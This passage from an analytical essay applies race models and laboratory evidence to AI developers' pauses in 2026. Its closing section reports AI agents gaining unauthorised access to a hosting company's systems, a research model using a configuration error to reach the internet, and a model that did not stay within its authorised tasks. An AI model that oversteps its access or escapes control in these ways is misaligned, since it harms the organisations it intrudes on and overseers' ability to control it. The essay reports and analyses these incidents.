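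This schedule would slow a race much less than Tan's formula requires. A firm would donate 40% of its total profits only if those profits reached about 32% of world output. The donations would also go to the common good, not to the losing developer. Any benefit they gave both players would cancel, just as the shared disaster does. If the follower receives nothing else, the leader has to give away 80% of the prize to raise the preemption threshold to 6.25, while giving away 40% raises it only to 2.08.

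*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* reaches a more favourable result by adding the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which teams trade safety for speed. There, too, the clause works by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. Suppose two teams regard a rival's victory as no better than disaster, but value donated money 80% as much as money they keep. If the winner must donate half the prize, the average chance of disaster falls from 67% to 45%, and each team's expected payoff roughly doubles, from 0.17 to 0.36 (author's calculation from the paper's formulas). Both teams would therefore gain by signing before they knew who was ahead.

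Firms might still hesitate to sign for fear that others would not, so the paper proposes an assurance contract, under which the clause takes effect only once every competitor has joined. It finds that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities.

Outside the model, a firm may be less willing to sign once it sees a realistic chance of a windfall, because the promise then costs it more. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore regard the project as urgent. They acknowledge that investors might prefer firms that had not signed, and suggest that signatories could donate shares instead of cash so that they could still raise capital on attractive terms. To prevent evasion, they would apply the clause to subsidiaries and count the proceeds from selling an AI system as profit. Small payments before the windfall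 would be evidence that the firm meant to be bound.

None of this would necessarily bind a winner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* relays a concern of O'Keefe and colleagues that a firm with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. Even moderate doubt that the winner will pay would weaken the clause. If both players in Tan's race see an even chance that the winner will hand over the promised 40%, the expected share is 20% and the preemption threshold is 2.08, so the promise loses five sixths of the effect it would have if they fully trusted it.

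Some of the prize may also be impossible to share. The windfall model treats the prize as divisible, like money, but Tan's states compete largely for military and political dominance. If that dominance made up more than 60% of the prize, the winner could give away everything else and still not reach a share of 0.4.

The clause remains a proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American company law would permit it, but were not very confident that firms should adopt it. In May 2026, Tan described it only as a possible solution and named no firm that had signed it.

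### Liability when the public also benefits

Tan's planner counts only the prize and the losses of the two players. Choi and colleagues also include the benefits to consumers, and therefore reach a different rule for liability. A firm has the right incentive when

external harm / liability = external benefit / profit

External harm is the damage to society beyond what the firm pays, and external benefit is what consumers gain beyond what they pay. The firm's share of the harm should equal its share of the benefit.

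Suppose a safe system earns the firm 1 and gives consumers another 3, while an unsafe one causes damage of 100. The firm receives a quarter of the benefit, so it should be liable for a quarter of the damage, or 25. If it has to decide once, without testing, it will then deploy when the risk is below 3.8%, which is also the best limit for society. With liability for the full 100, it would refuse any risk above 1% and withhold systems worth having (author's calculation).

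For the same reason, the charge in Tan's model is lower if a safe deployment also benefits every player, whoever deploys. If the benefit to each player is 1, the charge needed to make the race start at the planner's threshold falls from 20 to 12. If the benefit is 2.5, no charge is needed, because the race already starts at that threshold. Harm to other countries would raise the charge again.

Choi and colleagues treat liability as only the first step. It aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm may still deploy early to get ahead of the other. The second step is to reduce the advantage of being first and make the systems less similar. They suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and better access to computing power and data for academic researchers. Open-weight models would reduce the disadvantage of coming second, but they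 would also make dangerous capabilities available to more people, an effect the two-firm model leaves out.

Higher liability could do part of the second job. In the earlier example with a perfect test and perfectly correlated risks, both firms deployed early when an unsafe system cost its owner 50. At a cost above about 51, both firms waiting would also be an equilibrium, and above 60 it would be the only one (author's calculation). The extra liability does no harm in this example because the test catches every unsafe system. With an imperfect test, higher liability could also discourage firms from later releasing systems that society would want.

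Regulators may also lack the information they need to set the right charge. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, cited by Choi and colleagues, find that a tax on expected harm does not achieve the best outcome when regulators cannot observe what developers believe about the risk. They instead propose regulating in two stages, with one set of rules for experiments and another for public release.

Choi and colleagues argue for direct regulation because governments have few ways to change how similar AI systems are or how much an early release is worth, and because fear of missing out makes a race more likely. They suggest that rules based on risk assessment, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be justified to prevent premature deployment. A rule that forbids an unsafe release can stop both firms without having to make each prefer to wait. But it binds only firms in its jurisdiction, and Choi and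 colleagues expect international competition to make such rules hard to adopt. They cite the American government's aim of removing burdensome regulation and European plans to delay parts of the AI Act, and conclude that avoiding a global race may require cooperation between the United States and China.

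## Evidence from laboratory games and scientific races

Remedies that change payoffs work only if people respond to payoffs roughly as the models assume. Laboratory experiments have studied these responses, but most include either a race to be first or a disaster that everyone shares, not both.

### Racing for an investment

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) ran a race in nearly continuous time with 72 undergraduates. Each student watched the value of an investment on a screen. It started at 50, moved up or down by 3% five times a second with a slight upward trend, and could vanish at any moment. Each student also had a private cost between 50 and 80, and could press a key at any time to collect the current value minus that cost.

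The students played ten periods alone, then 25 in groups of three, where only the first to invest earned anything, and then ten more alone. Each point was worth 5 cents in the solo periods and 15 cents in the group periods, and the average student earned $19.56.

A student playing alone should wait until the value rises to 1.5 times the cost in one version of the game and 1.8 times in the other. In a group of three, the threat from rivals should make students invest much earlier, and at almost the same value in both versions. The table shows these predictions (author's calculation from the paper's formulas).

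| Private cost | Alone, first version | Alone, second version | In a group of three, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 90 | 60 |
| 65 | 98 | 117 | 70 |
| 80 | 120 | 144 | 80 |

When playing alone, the median student invested at about 80 in the first version and 87 in the second. In groups, the median was 66 or 67 in both versions. Students in groups invested close to the predicted values, while those playing alone mostly invested too early. The student with the lowest cost in a group won about 80% of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5% of the time. The journal version, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010), reaches the same main conclusions.

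Students in groups also invested earlier as they gained experience, which the theory does not predict. At first they waited for a profit of about 7 or 8 points, close to the equilibrium for players who always demand the same profit. By the last group period, the profit they demanded had fallen to about 4.4 points in the first version and 2.7 in the second (author's calculation from the estimated trends). The best fixed demand against the rivals they faced was 7.5 points, so by the end the students were investing earlier than was best for them.

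These results support the mechanism that Tan takes from Fudenberg and Tirole. The features of the investment that gave a lone student reason to wait longer had no detectable effect on students who feared a rival. But the experiment does not test whether the risk of a shared disaster also stops affecting when players act, because nobody could lose money. The software blocked any investment below cost, so the students never faced the choice that players face in Tan's suicide region. They also changed groups every period, so they had little chance to build the trust that joint waiting requires.

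Wars of attrition, like the one that ends the race in *Racing to Ruin* when news of a stop travels slowly, give similar results in the laboratory. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) ran 3,800 such contests, in which firms decided when to leave an overcrowded market. Players left close to the predicted times, and they behaved much the same whether the instructions described the stakes as gains or losses.

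### Averting a shared loss

Experiments on climate change cover the other half of the problem, a loss that every player shares. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave 40 euros to each student in a group of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account. If the account reached 120 euros, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone faced a known probability of losing all of it. The two middle columns of the table are the author's calculation.

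| Probability of loss | Each keeps if all pay half | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 20 | 36 | 0 of 10 |

A greater danger clearly produced more restraint, as Fudenberg and Koh's models predict. The shared loss does not cancel out of a player's decision here because each payment helps the group avoid it.

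Even so, half of the groups facing a 90% risk missed the target, although most came close. Reaching it would have left each student with five times as much as paying nothing. But no student could pay more than 40 of the 120 euros, so a student who expected the others to pay nothing had no reason to contribute. Mutual failure is therefore also an equilibrium, as mutual racing is in a stag hunt.

Students in that experiment knew exactly how much they had to pay to avoid catastrophe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that groups who knew the threshold for catastrophe almost always avoided it, even if they did not know how bad it would be, but that cooperation collapsed when groups did not know where the threshold lay.

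In a simple example, ten players with 30 euros each decide at the same time how much to give, up to 10 euros. If the gifts add up to less than a threshold, every player loses 15 euros. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 50 euros and expects the others to give 5 each. A player who gives 4 instead of 5 saves 1 euro but loses 15, so nobody has a reason to give less (author's calculation).

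Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100. Giving 1 euro less raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs the player 0.15 euros on average. Each player therefore keeps the money, although each euro withheld costs the group 1.5 euros in expected losses. So nobody gives anything, and the disaster is certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect, because a loss between 10 and 20 euros still averages 15.

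In this example, cooperation can survive if the range of possible thresholds is less than 15 euros wide. Doubling the loss would double that limit, so a group facing a worse disaster can cooperate with less knowledge of where the threshold lies. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in another experiment in 2014. Groups that knew roughly where the threshold lay often stayed on the safe side, while groups that were very unsure almost always crossed it.

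This is a warning for agreements to pace AI development. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms know exactly how far they can go safely, as players do in the easy laboratory case. In *Racing to Ruin*, nobody knows what level of technology would trigger the disaster, but the race can still stop because each firm sees the other stop and responds, which players who choose simultaneously cannot do.

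None of the climate games has a prize for moving first. A student who refuses to pay saves a few euros, and the others can still make up the difference. In Tan's race, a player who breaks a pact takes the whole prize and ends the game. The climate games therefore show that people will make sacrifices to avoid a shared disaster, but do not test whether they would do so when a rival could profit from their restraint.

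### Scientists racing to publish

Scientists race for their careers, often for years, while students in laboratory experiments race for a few dollars over a few minutes. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, study structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so researchers can separate the quality of the work from the importance of the protein.

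Hill and Stein estimated the potential of 20,434 projects by predicting how often other scientists would cite the results. They used only facts available before the work began, such as the organism a protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Among ordinary laboratories, about 6% of projects at the 10th percentile of potential were in a race with another team, and the share was almost four percentage points higher at the 90th percentile.

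The high-potential projects were also finished faster and had lower-quality results, but important proteins might be harder to work on. Hill and Stein therefore compared them with projects by publicly funded structural genomics consortia, which aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If important proteins were harder, the consortia should have the same difficulty with them. The table shows the estimated differences between high-potential and low-potential projects (author's calculation from the paper's regressions).

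| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference due to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to completion | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

The last column gives the effect of competition only if no other difference between the groups has a larger effect for important proteins. Hill and Stein consider the quality estimate conservative, since the consortia may compete a little too. Controlling for the size and complexity of the protein hardly changes the results. The quality gap also appears among projects led by the same scientist, although the difference in speed is not statistically significant there.

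Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they asked some structural biologists to imagine that a rival team was probably working on the same project, and others to imagine that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six checks. Only 309 of about 3,000 biologists completed the survey, and they reported what they would do rather than what they did. But scientists in every other field surveyed also planned to finish sooner when they expected a rival.

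Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they received less attention than the winners. Scientists rush even though the follower, in the terms of a preemption game, keeps a considerable share of the prize.

The field evidence is consistent with Tan's result that a more valuable prize leads to earlier and less careful work, but the value of the prize is not enough on its own, since scientists in the consortia spent slightly longer on important proteins. Important projects also attract more teams, so part of the effect comes from the number of rivals, whereas Tan's model always has two players.

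A poor protein structure is not a shared catastrophe. It can be useless for designing drugs, but another team can redo the work, and later deposits closed about three quarters of the quality gap. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971. A rushed structure also does not ruin the rival team, and may even give it the chance to publish a better one. The data therefore cannot show whether scientists would slow down if a mistake by either team would hurt both.

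### An AI race with a private risk

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, come closer to combining a race with a disaster. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A game lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

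Unsafe choices increased the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything, while the losing player did not face this risk. For a player who won or tied after always choosing Unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. This is not very surprising, because a player could gain a lot by taking a small risk. Against a rival who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win. Even in the 90% version, that choice carried a risk of only 10% and raised the player's expected payoff from 59 points to about 99. The difference in maximum risk should have mattered to pairs that slid into constant Unsafe play, because if both players always chose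 Unsafe, each could expect only 7 points in the 90% version, compared with 27 in the 60% version (author's calculation).

The rival's behaviour predicted choices better than the level of risk did. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe (author's conversion of the estimates). This fits the idea that suspicion spreads in a race. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind was significantly associated with more Unsafe play in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and then only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated association was negative. Fernández Domingos and Han decided on these analyses after their original predictions had failed,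 and they warn against interpreting the results as causal.

They also note that their experiment covers private risk, not collective risk. In theory, a private risk should slow a race more than a shared one, because a player can avoid it by letting the rival win. If people barely react even to a private risk, an experiment in which they ignored a shared one would not prove Tan right, because they might pay little attention to any danger while racing.

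### An experiment that would separate the views

A decisive experiment would vary the size of the loss in several games while keeping the prize and the follower's share fixed. Participants would need to start with enough money to cover the largest possible loss, and be free to deploy even when they expected to lose money by doing so.

The dated example for Tan's payoffs gives predictions for such an experiment. A year in the model could be a few seconds of play. Each game would end at random with a hazard rate of 25% a year, to stop a lone player from waiting forever. The last row uses the game in which the prize stays at 2 and the chance of safety stays at 0.8 (author's calculation).

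| Game | Prediction for a loss of 10 | Prediction for a loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both players suffer the loss | First deployment at 4.8 | First deployment at 4.8 |
| Only the player who deploys suffers the loss | First deployment at 10.0 | First deployment at 11.7 |
| One player without a rival | Deployment at 17.7 | Deployment at 19.1 |
| Both suffer the loss, but the prize never grows | Deploy if the rival is more than 70% likely to | Deploy if the rival is more than 85% likely to |

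If doubling the loss delays deployment when only the deploying player suffers it, but not when both do, then participants care about the loss and disregard it because they share it, as Tan argues. If doubling the loss delays deployment in both games, people delay to avoid a shared disaster even under the conditions most favourable to Tan's argument. If it has no effect in either game, the experiment shows only that participants neglect the danger.

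The game with a constant prize would test whether beliefs about the rival matter as stag hunt theory predicts. Some participants would face a computer that they know will deploy at a fixed moment. They should deploy just before the computer does, whether the loss is 10 or 20. Others would face a person, and the experimenter would pay them for accurately estimating how likely that person was to deploy. If fear of a shared disaster can stop a race, people should deploy less often against a human rival when the loss is larger, and those who still deploy should be the ones who thought their rival most likely to.

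Risk aversion could make these results harder to interpret. In Tan's payoffs, the leader pays the cost of deployment even if there is a disaster. A further loss of 1 may bother a participant more after losing 20 than after losing 10, so a larger shared loss could delay deployment slightly even if the participant reasons exactly as Tan assumes. The experimenter could avoid this by collecting the cost only after a safe deployment. Leader and follower would then lose the same amount in a disaster, and the size of that loss could not affect the choice between leading and following, whatever the participant's attitude to risk (author's derivation).

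Testing other parts of the theory would require further games. A game that tests pacing would have to let players slow down and speed up again while watching each other. To test Choi and colleagues' account, the experimenter would vary how similar the two systems are and how much of the market the first player keeps.

The experiment would also have to be large, because Tan predicts no effect, and a small experiment can easily miss one that exists. With 72 students, Anderson and colleagues could not tell whether a gap of 1 to 3 points between their two versions of the race was real. Doubling the loss should delay deployment by 1.7 years when only the deploying player suffers it. To support Tan, the experiment would need enough pairs of players to rule out even a small fraction of that delay when both players suffer the loss.

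## What AI developers have done

The heads of the leading AI companies say they are already in a race in which all of them would share a disaster. Experiments have yet to test that combination properly. In the summer and autumn of 2026, some of the companies' systems escaped their control for a time, and the companies slowed parts of their work. These events are the closest thing so far to a test of what the theories predict after a visible accident.

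### What an accident should change

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", meaning a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself, although many people expect such a "Chernobyl moment" to frighten developers into cooperating. Tan's examples are a trading system that sets off a financial crash, a system balancing a power grid that cuts off hospitals, and somebody using an open model to make a new pathogen. The players may learn from a warning shot that a full disaster would do more damage than they thought, but the damage cancels out of the choice between leading and following. Players who trust their own systems more than their rivals' would speed up. An accident would help only if it changed the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to charge the leader or divide the prize. Tan expects voluntary pauses to achieve little for the same reason.

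This prediction concerns how bad a disaster would be, but people often learn more from an accident about how likely a disaster is, and Tan's preemption threshold does depend on that likelihood. With a deployment cost of 1 and no prize for the follower, the threshold rises from 1.25 to 2 if the players lower their estimate of the chance of safety from 0.8 to 0.5. In the dated example, if an accident convinces both players that safety research works only half as fast as they believed, the first deployment moves from year 4.8 to year 6.4, when the chance of ruin is 72% (author's calculation). A warning shot can therefore delay the race even in Tan's model, because players are less likely to win the prize with a system that will probably fail.

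When the race starts also depends on whose system fails. It starts later if both players agree that the player that had the accident is now less safe, but earlier if that player believes its repairs have made it the safer of the two.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a higher hazard favours restraint, but the effect of an accident depends on the firms' initial estimate of the hazard. With the earlier cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, an accident that raised their estimate of the effective hazard from 0.3 to 0.9 would make pacing possible, but each firm would still race if it expected the other to. Only an estimate above 1 would rule out permanent racing.

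A lasting slowdown would be evidence against Tan if liability, law and the division of the prize had not changed and the firms were no less confident that their systems would work. Continued racing would be evidence against Fudenberg and Koh only if the firms believed the hazard was above the upper cutoff.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Before the accidents, it had already made that promise depend on its position in the race. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month.

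This rule resembles the leader's best strategy in Tan's race, which is to wait until the rival is almost ready and then deploy. It is also consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where a firm level with its rival cannot make anyone safer by slowing down alone. The policy change is therefore not evidence for one theory over the other.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an October message that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June that year and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the message.

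By June, Anthropic had also promised to slow down if every rival did the same. Such a promise could help in a stag hunt. Tech Trenches dismisses the pledge as one Anthropic will never have to keep, because some rival will always refuse. This criticism is fair if the rival that refuses is close enough to matter.

In July, employees of several AI companies asked the American government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Fudenberg and Koh count 1,386 by September. According to the letter, every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In a stag hunt,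 such a letter could be useful even if nobody learned anything new about the danger from it, because each player needs to know that the others are worried too.

### Five cases of restraint

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it had paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had its own incidents, announced on 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

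In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of agents look for other ways out. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

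Anthropic's next delay, which did not follow an incident, was to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

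| What the company held back | For how long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: part of its frontier training, August | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Anthropic suspended some training after its own incidents |
| Anthropic: riskier training, summer | Several weeks | OpenAI paused some training after its own incident |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
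| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Anthropic released two new models on 9 November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, November | At least six weeks | OpenAI called for common limits on the day of the announcement |

Each company acted unilaterally. The two summer pauses overlapped, but each company was responding to trouble with its own systems, so neither pause shows that a company will pause in response to a rival's pause. A release during a rival's pause is also weak evidence of racing, because the company may have finished the model weeks before.

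These delays are small compared with the slowdown in the pacing model. A developer that stopped for six weeks every year and otherwise worked at full speed would still average 88% of its maximum speed (author's calculation), compared with 50% under pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's example.

### Agreement in words

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers throughout the industry must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace.

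The companies gave up little by making these endorsements. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, but their proposals depended on working together and, to some extent, on regulation. President Trump opposed a slowdown, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI said it would postpone its sale while it worked on safety, which is a more costly signal than an endorsement.

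On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. The signatories met officials on 3 December to set deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

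None of these milestones limits how fast a company may develop or changes what it gains by coming first. The auditors, like embedded evaluators, could still make restraint easier to sustain, but only if their findings reached rivals as well as the company's own board.

In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei calls for laws that would let authorities block the training or release of a dangerous model and keep companies liable for harm even if they comply with safety rules. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on its own, with an exception for safety work.

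On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limits as safeguards improve. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they want common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind, and that OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively.

Tan expects a warning shot to slow the race when it leads to a change in payoffs, so a slowdown after Congress adopted such rules would be consistent with Tan's prediction. As of early December 2026, the only agreement among the companies was the voluntary accord.

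### Private reasons to slow down

A loss that falls only on the company whose system fails slows that company in every model, including Tan's. OpenAI's pauses fit this explanation well. OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and such activity can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. A developer also has practical reasons to stop training a system that keeps escaping.

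OpenAI's September pause ended once the company had fixed the flaws it had found. This is consistent with a company repairing its own fault, but also with Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which a firm pauses until safety catches up and then continues. How far safety had caught up is also in some doubt. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

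Anthropic's November delay had two purposes. One was to improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Better alignment could reduce a danger to everybody. The other was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that contain what it has learned. A thief who copied them could give a rival Anthropic's latest work, so Anthropic would have reason to protect them even if AI posed no danger to anyone.

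Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to its business. This makes it more credible that the delay was real and costly, since false statements in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. Anthropic's shares rose by 16% on the day of Amodei's second essay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. But index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise does not show that investors rewarded the delay.

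A joint slowdown could also be profitable. In Fudenberg and Tirole's original model, two firms may both gain by adopting a technology late, even when there is no risk of disaster. UA.News relays a similar argument from Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, that each new AI model costs more than the last, so a slower race would give the laboratories a clearer path to profit. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the laboratories, does not think the industry should slow down. Each side's position matches its commercial interests, but this does not show that either is insincere.

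Competition law may hinder an agreement between rival AI developers to slow down, because it could look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A limit set by law would avoid this problem.

### How long a lead lasts

The lead in AI has changed hands often so far. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, recorded 17 changes of leader from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. A company in second place could usually expect the leader to be overtaken soon, and second place kept much of its value. Tan assumes, by contrast, that the first to deploy AGI takes nearly everything. In Tan's formula, a larger prize for the follower raises the preemption threshold.

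The best reply is that past leads are weak evidence here, because nobody has yet deployed the kind of system Tan has in mind. A leader whose AI could design its own successors might pull further ahead each week, until a seven-week lead became permanent. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet build its successor without human help but may be able to soon.

Short leads are reassuring only while being ahead is worth little. If a decisive capability arrives, they will make the race more dangerous, because a leader can gain little safety by using up a short lead.

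Anthropic waits 14 days by itself but wants the law to impose 60 to 90, possibly because the longer wait exceeds the median lead. A company that observed the longer wait alone could easily fall behind if this delayed its next model by the full period, while 14 days would use up less than a third of a typical lead (author's inference).

The lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, sets another limit. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate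 an international slowdown. They disagree partly about how much time safety needs, which matters because a leader can slow down alone for a few months but needs its rivals' agreement to slow down for years.

### Why these cases do not settle the question

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost that is not a strong source. These releases could fit either a racing equilibrium or Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and even the leader races if safety is too far behind. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to know who was ahead, how far safety lagged and how each firm expected its rivals to respond.

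Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic slowed down as much as it says. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Smaller experiments continued in the meantime, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up some of the lost time. Rivals face the same uncertainty, so if they did not match the delay, they may have been determined to race, or they may have doubted that Anthropic had slowed down much.

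The cases are also few and closely connected. Almost all of them involve two companies over five months, after a single run of incidents. In that time, one company went public, the other postponed doing so, and both lobbied over new laws. Nobody knows how fast the companies would have developed AI without the incidents, so the effect of the incidents on their speed is unknown.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if its safety work is not far enough along by January 2027. A start in January would be compatible with every theory. If Anthropic instead extended the delay for months while a rival overtook it, with no new law or liability and with an outside evaluator observing, that would be much harder to reconcile with Tan's prediction than anything the companies did in 2026.
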